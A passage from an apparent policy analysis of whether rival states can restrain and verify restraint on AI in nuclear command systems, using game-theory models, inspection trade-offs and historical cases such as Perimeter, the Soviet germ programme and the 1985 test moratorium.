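In Stafford and colleagues' model, lower hostility never increases the risk. But they assume that a shared disaster is worse for each state than losing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning that leaders may not see it that way. The warning cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

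### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In a stag hunt, A should restrain only if it is confident enough that B will too. Let p be the chance that B restrains. A's expected payoffs are:

Restrain: (1 − p)(−e − r)

Integrate: p(g − r) + (1 − p)(−2r)

Restraint is better when the first is greater than the second. Moving the terms in 1 − p to one side gives:

p(r − g) > (1 − p)(e − r)

A's gain from avoiding a needless war risk, on the left, has to outweigh its loss from being the only one to restrain. Solving for p gives:

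p > (e − r) ÷ (e − g)

With g = 1, e = 5 and r = 2, this is 3 ÷ 4, so A needs to be more than 75 percent sure of B. If backup command posts and better communications cut e to 3, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A state can therefore make restraint easier for itself without learning anything new about its rival.

Two states with stag hunt payoffs can still fail to show restraint. Suppose each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will integrate AI whatever happens. Each can then be at most 70 percent sure that the other will show restraint, so both integrate and get −4, though both would have preferred mutual restraint.

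*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence has this structure, making it a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, the paper argues, then racing for it also raises the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control over the AI. In the terms used here, the assumption that raises g also raises r.

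Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither country races. They argue that winning the race might not let a country dominate the others, so they lower the 4 to 3. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They also warn that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary. Similarly, if A secretly put AI into its nuclear command and B found out, B might no longer be 75 percent sure of A's restraint in any other tier.

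### Signals that could build trust

A could try to earn B's trust by making a sacrifice. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that sacrifices can work as signals between trustworthy states if those states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

A signal may not meet that condition merely because A takes a loss to send it. Suppose B will integrate unless a signal from A persuades it to restrain. If A has stag hunt payoffs, persuading B raises A's payoff from −4 to 0, so A would accept a loss of up to 4 to send the signal. If A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it can persuade B and then integrate, which raises its payoff from −4 to 1, so it would accept a loss of up to 5. Because a state that plans to cheat would accept a larger loss than one that plans to restrain, B learns little from seeing A take the loss.

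A signal that makes later integration more expensive works better. Suppose A keeps computers in its command centres that cannot run large AI models, and having to replace them would reduce its payoff from any later integration by 2. A state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would then get −1 instead of 1 by integrating alone, so it would prefer restraint. B no longer needs to know which kind of state A is, only that the computers are really there.

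*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tests Kydd's theory in laboratory experiments and finds strong support for its predictions about the direction in which signals change behaviour. The experiments do not show how much a government would trust a signal about software it cannot see.

### Restraint when the game repeats

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would integrate AI even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so trust is not enough to sustain restraint. But states face the choice repeatedly, so each can threaten to respond if it catches the other cheating.

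Suppose both states show restraint until one catches the other integrating AI into its nuclear forces, after which both integrate it permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let D be the discount factor, which measures how much a state values future payoffs. At D = 0.9, a payoff in the next period is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. Let q be the chance in each period that a state catches its rival cheating.

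A state that cheats for one period gains g − r. If its rival catches it, it then gets −2r in every later period instead of 0. That loss is worth:

2rD + 2rD² + 2rD³ + … = 2rD ÷ (1 − D)

Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2rD ÷ (1 − D) ≥ g − r

The chance of detection therefore has to be at least:

q ≥ (1 − D)(g − r) ÷ (2rD)

With g = 3, r = 2 and D = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 3.6, or about 3 percent per period. Cheating repeatedly does not change the threshold, because a state that has escaped detection faces the same choice again. The threat is also credible, because if one state integrates, the other does best by integrating too.

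A 3 percent chance of detection is enough only because the punishment never ends. The table shows the chance needed if both states return to restraint after a time.

| Discount factor D | Punishment lasts forever | Punishment lasts five periods | Punishment lasts one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 13% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 26% | 50% |

A leader who expects a war within weeks will care much less about the long term than one planning for the next twenty years. A bargain that holds in peacetime could therefore fail in a crisis, although installing and testing a complex system may take too long for either state to cheat at the last moment.

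A slow response also weakens the threat. If B cheats openly and A takes several periods to install its own system, B gains 1 in each period before the punishment starts. At D = 0.9, B does better by cheating if A needs more than 15 periods. A restrained state can shorten the delay by keeping a tested model in a laboratory, but B may then suspect that A is preparing to cheat.

Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy than the grim trigger, a state starts with restraint and then copies what its rival did in the previous period. The states can return to restraint after a violation, but a single mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. If A wrongly believes that B has integrated, A integrates in the next period. B copies A one period later, when A has already returned to restraint, and the two keep taking turns integrating. Each state's payoff alternates between 1 and −7, averaging −3. A state can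 end the cycle by sometimes not responding to an apparent violation, but a rival that expects this has more reason to cheat.

States can follow strategies like these without a treaty. In tacit bargaining, one state changes what it does and waits to see whether its rival follows. A might delay a new AI system for a year and extend the delay only if B does the same. If B is sure that A is holding back and still integrates AI, A learns that B probably has more to gain from it than A had hoped.

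*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares tacit bargaining, negotiation and unilateral action, and lists kinds of uncertainty that complicate all three. A state may misrepresent what it is doing, its rival may have poor intelligence or misinterpret what it sees, and either government may lack control over its own side. In nuclear command, a contractor could add machine learning to A's warning system in a routine update without the leader's knowledge. B might then discover a violation that A's leader never ordered.

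Negotiation can make the terms clearer, but caring about the future does not always make agreement easier. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma. States that value the future more have a stronger reason to keep a deal, but also a stronger reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. A and B might both want limits on AI and still spend years arguing over which tiers to include.

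### What would break the bargain

The 3 percent result assumes that a cheater will still face its rival in later periods. If AI let it win permanently, there would be no punishment to fear. Suppose each period of cheating brings a 10 percent chance of a permanent victory worth 50. The expected gain from cheating rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, and punishment is possible only in the 90 percent of cases without a victory. The loss from permanent punishment is 36, so the required chance of detection becomes:

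6 ÷ (0.9 × 36) ≈ 19%

If the chance of victory were above about 41 percent, even certain detection would not be enough. Abraham and colleagues include a similar problem in the repeated version of their model, in which the game ends once a country develops AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given period.

False accusations also weaken the bargain, even when both states are honest. If there is a 5 percent chance in each period that one state wrongly accuses the other and both integrate AI permanently, the agreement lasts only 20 periods on average.

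A state also has less to lose by cheating, because the agreement may soon collapse anyway. Mutual restraint is worth 2r = 4 more than mutual integration in each period that it lasts. With no false accusations, this advantage is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. If the agreement has only a 95 percent chance of surviving each period, it is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 27.6. Cheating has to raise the chance of an accusation by enough to outweigh the gain of 1:

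Increase in the chance of accusation ≥ 1 ÷ (0.9 × 27.6) ≈ 4 percentage points

How much more often A accuses B when B cheats matters more than the total number of accusations. If A accuses B just as often when B is honest as when it cheats, B gains nothing by being honest. How well real governments could tell cheating from honesty depends on what they can inspect.

A third state can break the bargain between A and B even if they trust each other completely. The earlier stag hunt, with g = 1, e = 5 and r = 2, can be extended to three states by assuming that an integrating state gains g over each restrained rival, a restrained state loses e to each integrating rival, and every state bears a war risk of r from every system. State C has already integrated, and A is certain that B will restrain.

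If A also restrains, it loses 5 to C and bears a war risk of 2, for a total of −7. If A integrates, it gains 1 over B and bears a war risk of 4 from two systems, for a total of −3. A integrates because of C, even though it has no dispute with B. B now faces two integrating rivals. It would get −14 by restraining and −6 by integrating, so it integrates too.

Adding a third state weakens restraint even before anyone integrates AI, because a single system gives its owner an advantage over two rivals but adds only one system's worth of war risk. If all three states are restraining, A would gain 2 (1 over each rival) and lose 2 by integrating, so it no longer has a clear reason to hold back. In the two-state game, integrating would have left A worse off by 1.

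Punishment also becomes less precise. If A integrates AI to punish C, it exposes B to the same system, and B may not know whether A is responding to C or breaking its promise to B. India would face this problem with China and Pakistan if all three tried to limit AI in their nuclear forces. A response meant for China could lead Pakistan to abandon its own limits.

Adding states to a race does not always make it more dangerous. When Stafford and colleagues extended their model to three states, a race with one leader and two states behind was safest when hostility was fairly low or the less advanced technology was unlikely to work. A three-way tie was safest when hostility was high and that technology worked fairly well.

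A and B can avoid part of the problem by exchanging promises not to use AI against each other's command systems. A could still defend itself against C with whatever AI it has, so C's choices give A less reason to break such a promise than to abandon a ban on AI in its own warning centres.

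## Can a state check that its rival is restrained?

Suppose State B signs a promise to keep machine learning out of its warning centres. State A's satellites can count B's missile silos, but they cannot show what software B's officers run. A could ask to inspect the warning centres, but B would probably refuse, because the inspectors might also learn how to blind the centres. No existing method is likely to give A firm proof that B is complying. B might still keep to some limits, because it would gain little by breaking them.

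### Why software is harder to check than missiles

An AI model is a file, so it is harder to detect than a missile silo, which takes months to dig and stays in one place. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A model that classifies satellite data could be far smaller and run on servers the warning centre already has.

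If B's staff had already tested a model and trained with it, B could delete the model before an inspection and restore it the same evening. Installing a model for the first time would take much longer, because the staff would have to do that testing and training first, which would give A some chance of noticing.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI that experts everywhere would accept.

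A has to know that the software B shows contains no banned model, and that B has no other software it has not shown. A reliable test of a model would settle only the first question. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the same two problems for much more advanced AI and consider both difficult.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse to limit their weapons because the monitoring would reveal too much. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such limits are so rare, because a state can prove that it is keeping a promise by letting its rival monitor it. An agreement has to let a state see enough to catch its rival cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that the state must not learn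 so much that it would rather attack its rival, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

Their model shows what the transparency requirement depends on. In each period, B can work in secret on a new weapon, which here would be an AI system. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B keeps its promise if:

[s + t(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and t is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. R is the most that A can offer B for keeping the promise, G is what B gains from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating.

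The model assumes that success becomes public at once, so B loses its reward even if A's spies missed the work. But B could hide a finished AI system and would then lose the reward only if A detected it. The last column of the table covers that case by replacing the bracket in the condition with t alone. The inputs are illustrative, with R = 20 and k = 0.5.

| Chance of success per period (s) | Gain from success (G) | Detection needed if success becomes public | Detection needed if success stays secret |
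|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | None | 2.5% |
| 5% | 40 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 40 | 8.3% | 17.5% |

State A needs to monitor state B more closely when B can finish the work sooner or gain more from it. If A's own spies and satellites cannot provide that monitoring, B has to give A access, and the security requirement begins to matter.

Iraq shows what can happen when no level of inspection meets both requirements. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman trace this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so anyone who inspected it thoroughly would learn how to reach him. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took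 his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The INF negotiators got around the same difficulty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

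Coe and Vaynman do not discuss nuclear command, but it meets both conditions that they say make the trade-off severe. Detecting a capability that is small, quick to install and similar to civilian products requires intrusive inspection, and inspection is most dangerous where a state keeps other secrets in the same place. An inspector searching a warning centre for machine learning could learn which sensors feed the centre, how long officers take to assess an alarm and which backup links they would use. This is much the same information that A would need to keep B's leader from learning of an attack or ordering a response.

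The inspector might also learn about conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the more widely a state has built a technology into its armed forces and economy, the more an inspection reveals beyond what it is meant to check. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace includes nuclear command. A Chinese inspector looking for AI in American nuclear warning could therefore be examining the network that the United States would use to fight a conventional war over Taiwan.

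### The opacity trap

Secrecy can also delay negotiations until it is too late to keep a technology out of service. In *The Opacity Trap* (2026), the political scientist Justin Canfil examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House cites the article when discussing states' wish to stay flexible while a technology is new.

Canfil's working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised in 2026) explains how secrecy delays limits on new technologies. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but this secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leader learns that others are catching up, most technologies are already emerging or in use. The leader has reason to seek limits early only if it suspects that its lead will be short, and Canfil thinks few states are so far-sighted. He tests the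 theory on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and data on early agreements since 1850.

One-sided restraint could prolong this delay. If B leads in AI for nuclear warning and sees that A refuses to compete, B can expect its lead to last and has less reason to negotiate. A could weaken that expectation by keeping a tested model in its laboratory.

### Declarations, laws and shared standards

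The table lists the six main ways A can check on B, from least to most intrusive. The entries are inferences from how each method works, because states have tried few of these methods on AI in nuclear command.

| Method | Support work | Warning | Decision support | Launch execution | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Usually nothing | A claim, often vague | A claim, often vague | A fairly clear claim | Almost nothing |
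| Doctrine and law | Little | Little, unless the text names the software | Who must advise the leader | Who must give and carry out the order | An outline of the chain of command |
| Testing standards | How B tests its tools | How B tests any AI it admits using | How B tests any AI it admits using | Nothing if B bans AI there | Faults that the tests find |
| Demonstration | How crews use a tool | That officers can assess an alarm without AI | That staff can prepare options without AI | That a person must act at the equipment shown | Procedures and timing |
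| Intelligence | Contracts and suppliers | Staff numbers and reaction times | Very little | New links between warning centres and launchers | A's sources, if A publishes what it knows |
| Technical inspection | Software in repair depots | Software on the machines shown | Software on the machines shown | Whether a physical lock requires a person | Network layout, backups and flaws |

Six governments have made declarations about human control. A could not check most of these declarations even with perfect intelligence, because the governments have not specified which actions a person must perform. The governments may also disagree on what the command system includes. Su and colleagues write that in China, NC3 refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for watching, planning and directing forces.

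Official remarks sometimes reveal more than formal promises do. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, he explained that the AI his force was introducing was not yet "fully studied and worked out", even for some routine operations. His remarks are some evidence that Russia was bringing AI into support work, and the word "currently" leaves room for a change of policy.

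A more specific declaration would be easier to disprove. If B promised not to use machine learning in the program that merges its radar and satellite data, one leaked contract could show that B had lied. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Laws and published doctrine are harder to abandon than a promise made in a speech. India announced in 2003 that only a political council could authorise nuclear use, with an executive council to advise it. Neither that announcement nor the American law on carrying out a president's order shows what software prepares the advice. A ban on spending would reveal more, because legislators and auditors could search for forbidden contracts, but it would reassure a rival only if the legislators and auditors were independent and could publish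 some of what they found. An American ban would therefore be more convincing than a Chinese or Russian one. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat, treat that difference as a reason to avoid agreements.

Shared testing standards would show how B checks its AI, but not where B uses it. They are more useful for tasks where both states allow AI, such as maintenance, than for tasks where they have banned it. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise in which participants thought common tests would let states describe reliability in the same terms. Some participants warned that sharing too much would help an adversary improve its own systems. Test results could also reveal the conditions in which a warning model fails. The technical specialists thought states could agree on tests without revealing sensitive methods, but the institutions to set such standards are still underdeveloped.

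Nuclear-armed states have shared some safety technology before. Su and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right codes. They suggest states could also work together on ways to assess the risks of AI. A state can share these devices without showing its rival where it has installed them, and it may also be able to share a method for testing AI without revealing where it uses it.

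Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or a shared test, do not verify that a rival is keeping to a limit. They can still make an accident less likely, even if one state never finds out what software the other runs. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and they recommend confidence-building measures for the nearer term.

### Demonstrations and intelligence

B could invite A's officers to watch an exercise in which B's staff assess a simulated alarm using conventional software. This would show that the staff can do the work without AI, but not that they would do so in a crisis. B could protect its secrets by holding the exercise in a training centre with invented data, though A would then learn less about the centre B actually uses. No nuclear-armed state appears to have given its rival such a demonstration.

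A state could also use a demonstration to mislead. In the exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, some players proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development. B could do the same by showing A a prototype and describing it as B's most advanced system.

A can gather intelligence without B's permission. It can watch for job advertisements, purchases of computer chips, smaller crews in warning centres and faster reactions in exercises. None of these proves anything alone, but several together can substantially change A's estimate of whether B is restrained.

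Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B has put AI into its warning system. A then learns that B has halved the crew of a warning centre, which A would expect in 60 percent of cases with AI and 20 percent without it. The chance rises to:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

If A also finds a suspicious contract, which it would expect in 50 percent of cases with AI and 10 percent without, the chance that B is using AI rises to about 87 percent. If A looks for both signs and finds neither, the chance falls from 30 to about 11 percent. These figures assume that the two signs are independent and that B is not hiding them. If B keeps its full crew to deceive A, A can learn nothing from the crew's size.

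Staff numbers and contracts are most useful for checking warning centres, which operate all day and employ many people. They would reveal less about a decision-support model, which might run on a few servers in a bunker and assist a dozen planners. An automated launch system would probably be easier to notice than such a model, because B would have to connect its warning centres to its launchers and test the links, which would involve far more people.

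Intelligence also has a poor record against a state that hides things well. The United States learned about much of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. By 2002, American agencies expected to find so little direct evidence that they relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq still had active programmes. If A's analysts assume that B is good at hiding AI, they may likewise stop being reassured by a lack of evidence.

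A may be unable to use what it learns. If it publishes a stolen contract, B can find the leak and close it. Coe and Vaynman mention related research on this dilemma, in which exposing one violation makes the next harder to detect.

### Technical inspection

Inspectors could examine B's computers directly, but B might accept this only if they could do so without reading its software. They could do this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. B could register the fingerprint of an approved program, and inspectors could check that the program on a given computer still matched it. Someone would first have to confirm that the approved program contained no machine learning, and the check would not cover computers that B kept hidden.

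The scientists and engineers whom Wehsener and colleagues consulted suggested a more advanced method, zero-knowledge review. It uses mathematics to prove that a statement about a program is true without revealing the program. B might prove, for example, that a particular result came from the program it had registered. This would reveal less about its software than an ordinary inspection, but B could still leave another program out of the review.

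They also suggested tracking purchases of computing power. That could help A detect a very large AI project, but it would help less with a small warning model or a state that already has large data centres for other work. Dodge and Hochberg add that existing chip controls have gaps. They cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

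Hardware that enforces its own limits could reduce the need for repeated inspections. Patell and Guest discuss proposals for chips that would stop AI systems from having certain capabilities, but the technology might take several years to develop. B would also have to trust that A had not hidden a way to switch off the chips, since they would sit inside its nuclear command system.

Inspection looks most practical at the lowest and highest tiers. Maintenance software in a repair depot reveals less about how B would fight a nuclear war, although a list of faulty parts would still be sensitive. At the launch tier, inspectors might not need to read any software to check that a person has to turn a key or close a switch. They could inspect one launcher while the rest stayed secret, but B might have fitted the others differently.

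Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state had kept its promise. Both states would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and not to leak what they saw. That trust would be hard to give, because one leak could help an enemy cut a leader off from the country's nuclear forces. No public record shows that any nuclear-armed state has let a rival or a third party search its nuclear command system for AI.

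### How a restrained state can prove its own restraint

The restrained state, A, has the opposite problem. It may want B to believe that it keeps AI out of its warning centres, either to calm B or to persuade B to do the same, but to prove this it might have to show B how slowly its officers work.

Britain faced a similar problem between the world wars. Its navy opposed inspections of military stocks partly because some had fallen dangerously low, and the head of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against German attack, and officials feared that inspections would show France how little that guarantee was worth. Similarly, if A lets B watch its officers telephone other stations to confirm an alarm, B will learn both that A is restrained and how long the calls take.

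Patell and Guest consider the larger question of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are concerned that a rival might start a war to stop it from getting such AI. They compare four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands** means arranging to pay a price if the promise is broken, for instance by making the promise in public. A's leader would lose support if voters learned that AI was preparing nuclear options after all.
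- **Sunk costs** are paid at once, whatever the state does later. A could spend heavily on conventional warning software, but it could still add AI afterwards.
- **Installment costs** are paid in the future, also whatever the state does. Salaries for extra warning officers would be one if A had to keep paying them even after installing AI.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at once and recovered by keeping the promise. A could place money in an account held by a third country and lose it if it broke the limit.

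Patell and Guest expect sunk and installment costs to offer little reassurance, because a state that planned to cheat would accept them too. Tying hands and reducible costs change what a state gains by cheating, but in A's case only if somebody finds out, because a leader who installs AI in secret loses neither votes nor the deposit.

The strongest measure discussed is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes breaking a promise very difficult or impossible. For advanced AI this would be extremely hard, since the United States would have to control what all its most capable systems could do and what they helped to invent. A state that limits AI only in its nuclear forces has a smaller task. It could leave out any electronic connection between its warning computers and its launchers, so that software could not fire a missile without people to pass on the order. A guarantee about decision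 support would be harder, because a planner could consult a model on a separate computer and type in the result.

Two other difficulties from the paper apply to nuclear command to different degrees. The first is that a state might become so powerful that no penalty could hurt it. This is much less of a concern here, because a better warning model would not protect either A or B from the other's submarines. Each would remain exposed to retaliation, so penalties could still deter it.

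The second is that a government's aims can change. This applies fully to nuclear command, where a new leader can order new software and may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy to renew reassurances, but accept that statements are weak evidence when a government gives up nothing by making them. Regular talks would work better for A alongside a physical barrier that would take a new leader months to remove.

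They also argue that a rival may not need complete confidence. Foreign governments are unsure whether overwhelming AI power is possible, whether the United States would get it and how it would use it, so modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Similarly, a law, a few demonstrations and an obvious physical barrier might together persuade B that it can leave AI out of its own warning system if it is already nearly convinced, even if none would be enough alone.

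### Limits that hold without inspection

Dodge and Hochberg argue that better methods could not solve the problem. They write that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary, and that it cannot be done for AI because models are proprietary. Their argument concerns AI in general, and a limit on one military network would be narrower than a limit on a country's whole AI industry. But a state guards that network more closely than any other, so the narrower limit is not clearly easier to check.

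Detection may not be enough either, because a state may not act on the violations it finds. Drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If A detected 20 percent of B's violations but acted on only a quarter of those, B would face a 5 percent chance of punishment, below the 7.5 percent needed in the earlier example with a gain of 40 and a hidden system. States have also cheated on past weapons agreements, sometimes for years.

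An article in War on the Rocks that applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI adds a political objection. Some nuclear agreements relied partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. States may have no such reason for restraint in a race that might give one of them a lasting monopoly on powerful AI. The objection is weaker for AI in nuclear command, as long as both states can still retaliate.

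B may keep a limit that A cannot inspect if it would gain little by breaking it. This is the best reply to the sceptics. Coe and Vaynman find that states can do without inspections when their own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way largely because spies could see a battleship under construction. A can see much less of the AI in B's command system, so a limit on it would have to rely mainly on B having little temptation to cheat. In the earlier table, halving B's gain from 40 to 20 cuts the chance of detection A needs from 7.5 to 2.5 percent, even if B can hide the finished system.

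How much B would gain depends on the tier and on B's forces. A warning model might save a few minutes, which would tempt B most if B relied on missiles in silos. A secret automated launch system could not deter A, but it might still appeal to a leader who wanted to be sure of retaliation after a first strike.

Decision support is harder to judge because nobody has shown how much AI improves a leader's choices, so A cannot easily estimate how tempted B would be to cheat. A would also see fewer signs of cheating in this tier than in any other. An unverified promise not to use AI to plan attacks on A's command system would be even weaker, because B could gain a great deal from breaking it in a war and A might not find out until the attack began.

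A can reduce B's temptation to cheat without B's help. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already faces a hundred. If A had extra submarines, hidden launchers and backup command posts, these could similarly reduce the monitoring needed for limits on AI, by making a secret model in B's command centre less useful against A.

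B's promise not to install the system could spare A some dangerous precautions, such as launch on warning, even though sceptics could object that B had little reason to install it anyway. That would work only if A's planners also believed that B would gain little by cheating.

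## What happened when states restrained themselves before

How long a state restrains itself evidently depends on more than whether it can check on its rival. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and never went back to them, although it could not inspect Soviet laboratories and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own programme. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1985, when seismometers could already detect most underground tests, but resumed less than 19 months later.

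The United States never copied Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow both made deep cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said in a secret speech that the agency's "main objective" was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy" (National Security Archive, 2018). The Perimeter system, in development since the 1970s, was meant to send the order even if the leaders were dead.

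In most accounts, the leadership must first switch the system on. If its sensors then detect a nuclear attack and the General Staff stops answering, launch authority passes to officers in a protected bunker, and rockets radio the launch order to the surviving missiles.

Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that specialists disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, was one of the best witnesses. His obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a troubled, partly automatic system that he had to perfect, and says it entered service in 1985. The most important point of disagreement is whether the officers in the bunker could refuse to launch. If they could, Perimeter delegated the decision to people the leadership had chosen in advance; otherwise,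 it was close to the automatic "dead hand" of popular accounts.

The United States had the same problem and relied on people to solve it. For almost thirty years, until 1990, it kept a command plane in the air around the clock with a general aboard who could send launch orders. It had its own rockets carrying radio transmitters, but a crew had to launch them. According to Horowitz, a person also had to activate the American system for sending emergency orders, which then delivered the orders automatically.

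Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so American leaders did not choose this approach in response to it. Bruce Blair described the system publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Until then, no American president faced public pressure to match it, and Moscow could not use it to win concessions.

Some former Soviet officials later said the system was meant to calm their own leaders. A leader who knew retaliation would follow in any case could wait out a doubtful alarm. That is plausible, but no public record shows a Soviet leader waiting for that reason.

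The years since 1993 are a better test of restraint. American governments have known about Perimeter throughout that time, but none is known to have built an equivalent, and they had little reason to because they had missile submarines at sea.

### Germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, regardless of what the Soviet Union did. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable in battle, and they worried that American work on a cheap weapon of mass killing would help poorer countries build one. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon also thought the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

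The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth and accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

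Nixon's decision to end the American germ weapons programme did not reassure the people running the Soviet one. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the United States was still making germ weapons. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States contributed to the mistake, because an American deception operation had fed the Soviets false hints of a secret programme.

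American nuclear weapons protected the United States from most of the danger posed by the Soviet germ weapons programme. A large germ attack by missile or bomber would have looked much like a nuclear attack and risked the same response. The programme also did not help Moscow find American submarines or destroy American missiles.

Nuclear weapons were much less useful against a covert attack. A president would have had to know that an outbreak was deliberate, and who had caused it, before retaliating. Outsiders argued about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for more than a decade, even though it happened beside a suspected weapons laboratory. Nixon kept vaccines and medical research, which offered some protection, but Soviet scientists were working on strains that would resist treatment.

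The United States accepted that remaining risk and did not resume production. Most of the people known to have died from the Soviet weapons programme were Soviet citizens killed by an accident in their own city. Shanahan similarly argues that many of AI's dangers fall first on the state that adopts it.

The treaty has not ended the suspicion. In 2022 Russia brought a complaint about American biological work to the UN Security Council. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) accuses Russia of acting in bad faith and using disinformation to justify its war in Ukraine. Without an agreed inspection system, neither government can easily disprove the other's allegations.

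### The Soviet test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The pause was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the pause several times.

President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to keep testing to check existing warheads, develop new ones and study weapons for missile defence. Its officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could stop with little disadvantage. They also remembered that in 1961 Moscow had ended an earlier pause that both countries were observing by carrying out a large series of tests.

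The United States carried out about 20 tests during the Soviet pause. Moscow could tell, because Washington announced many of them and seismometers could detect most of the rest. In December 1986, the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

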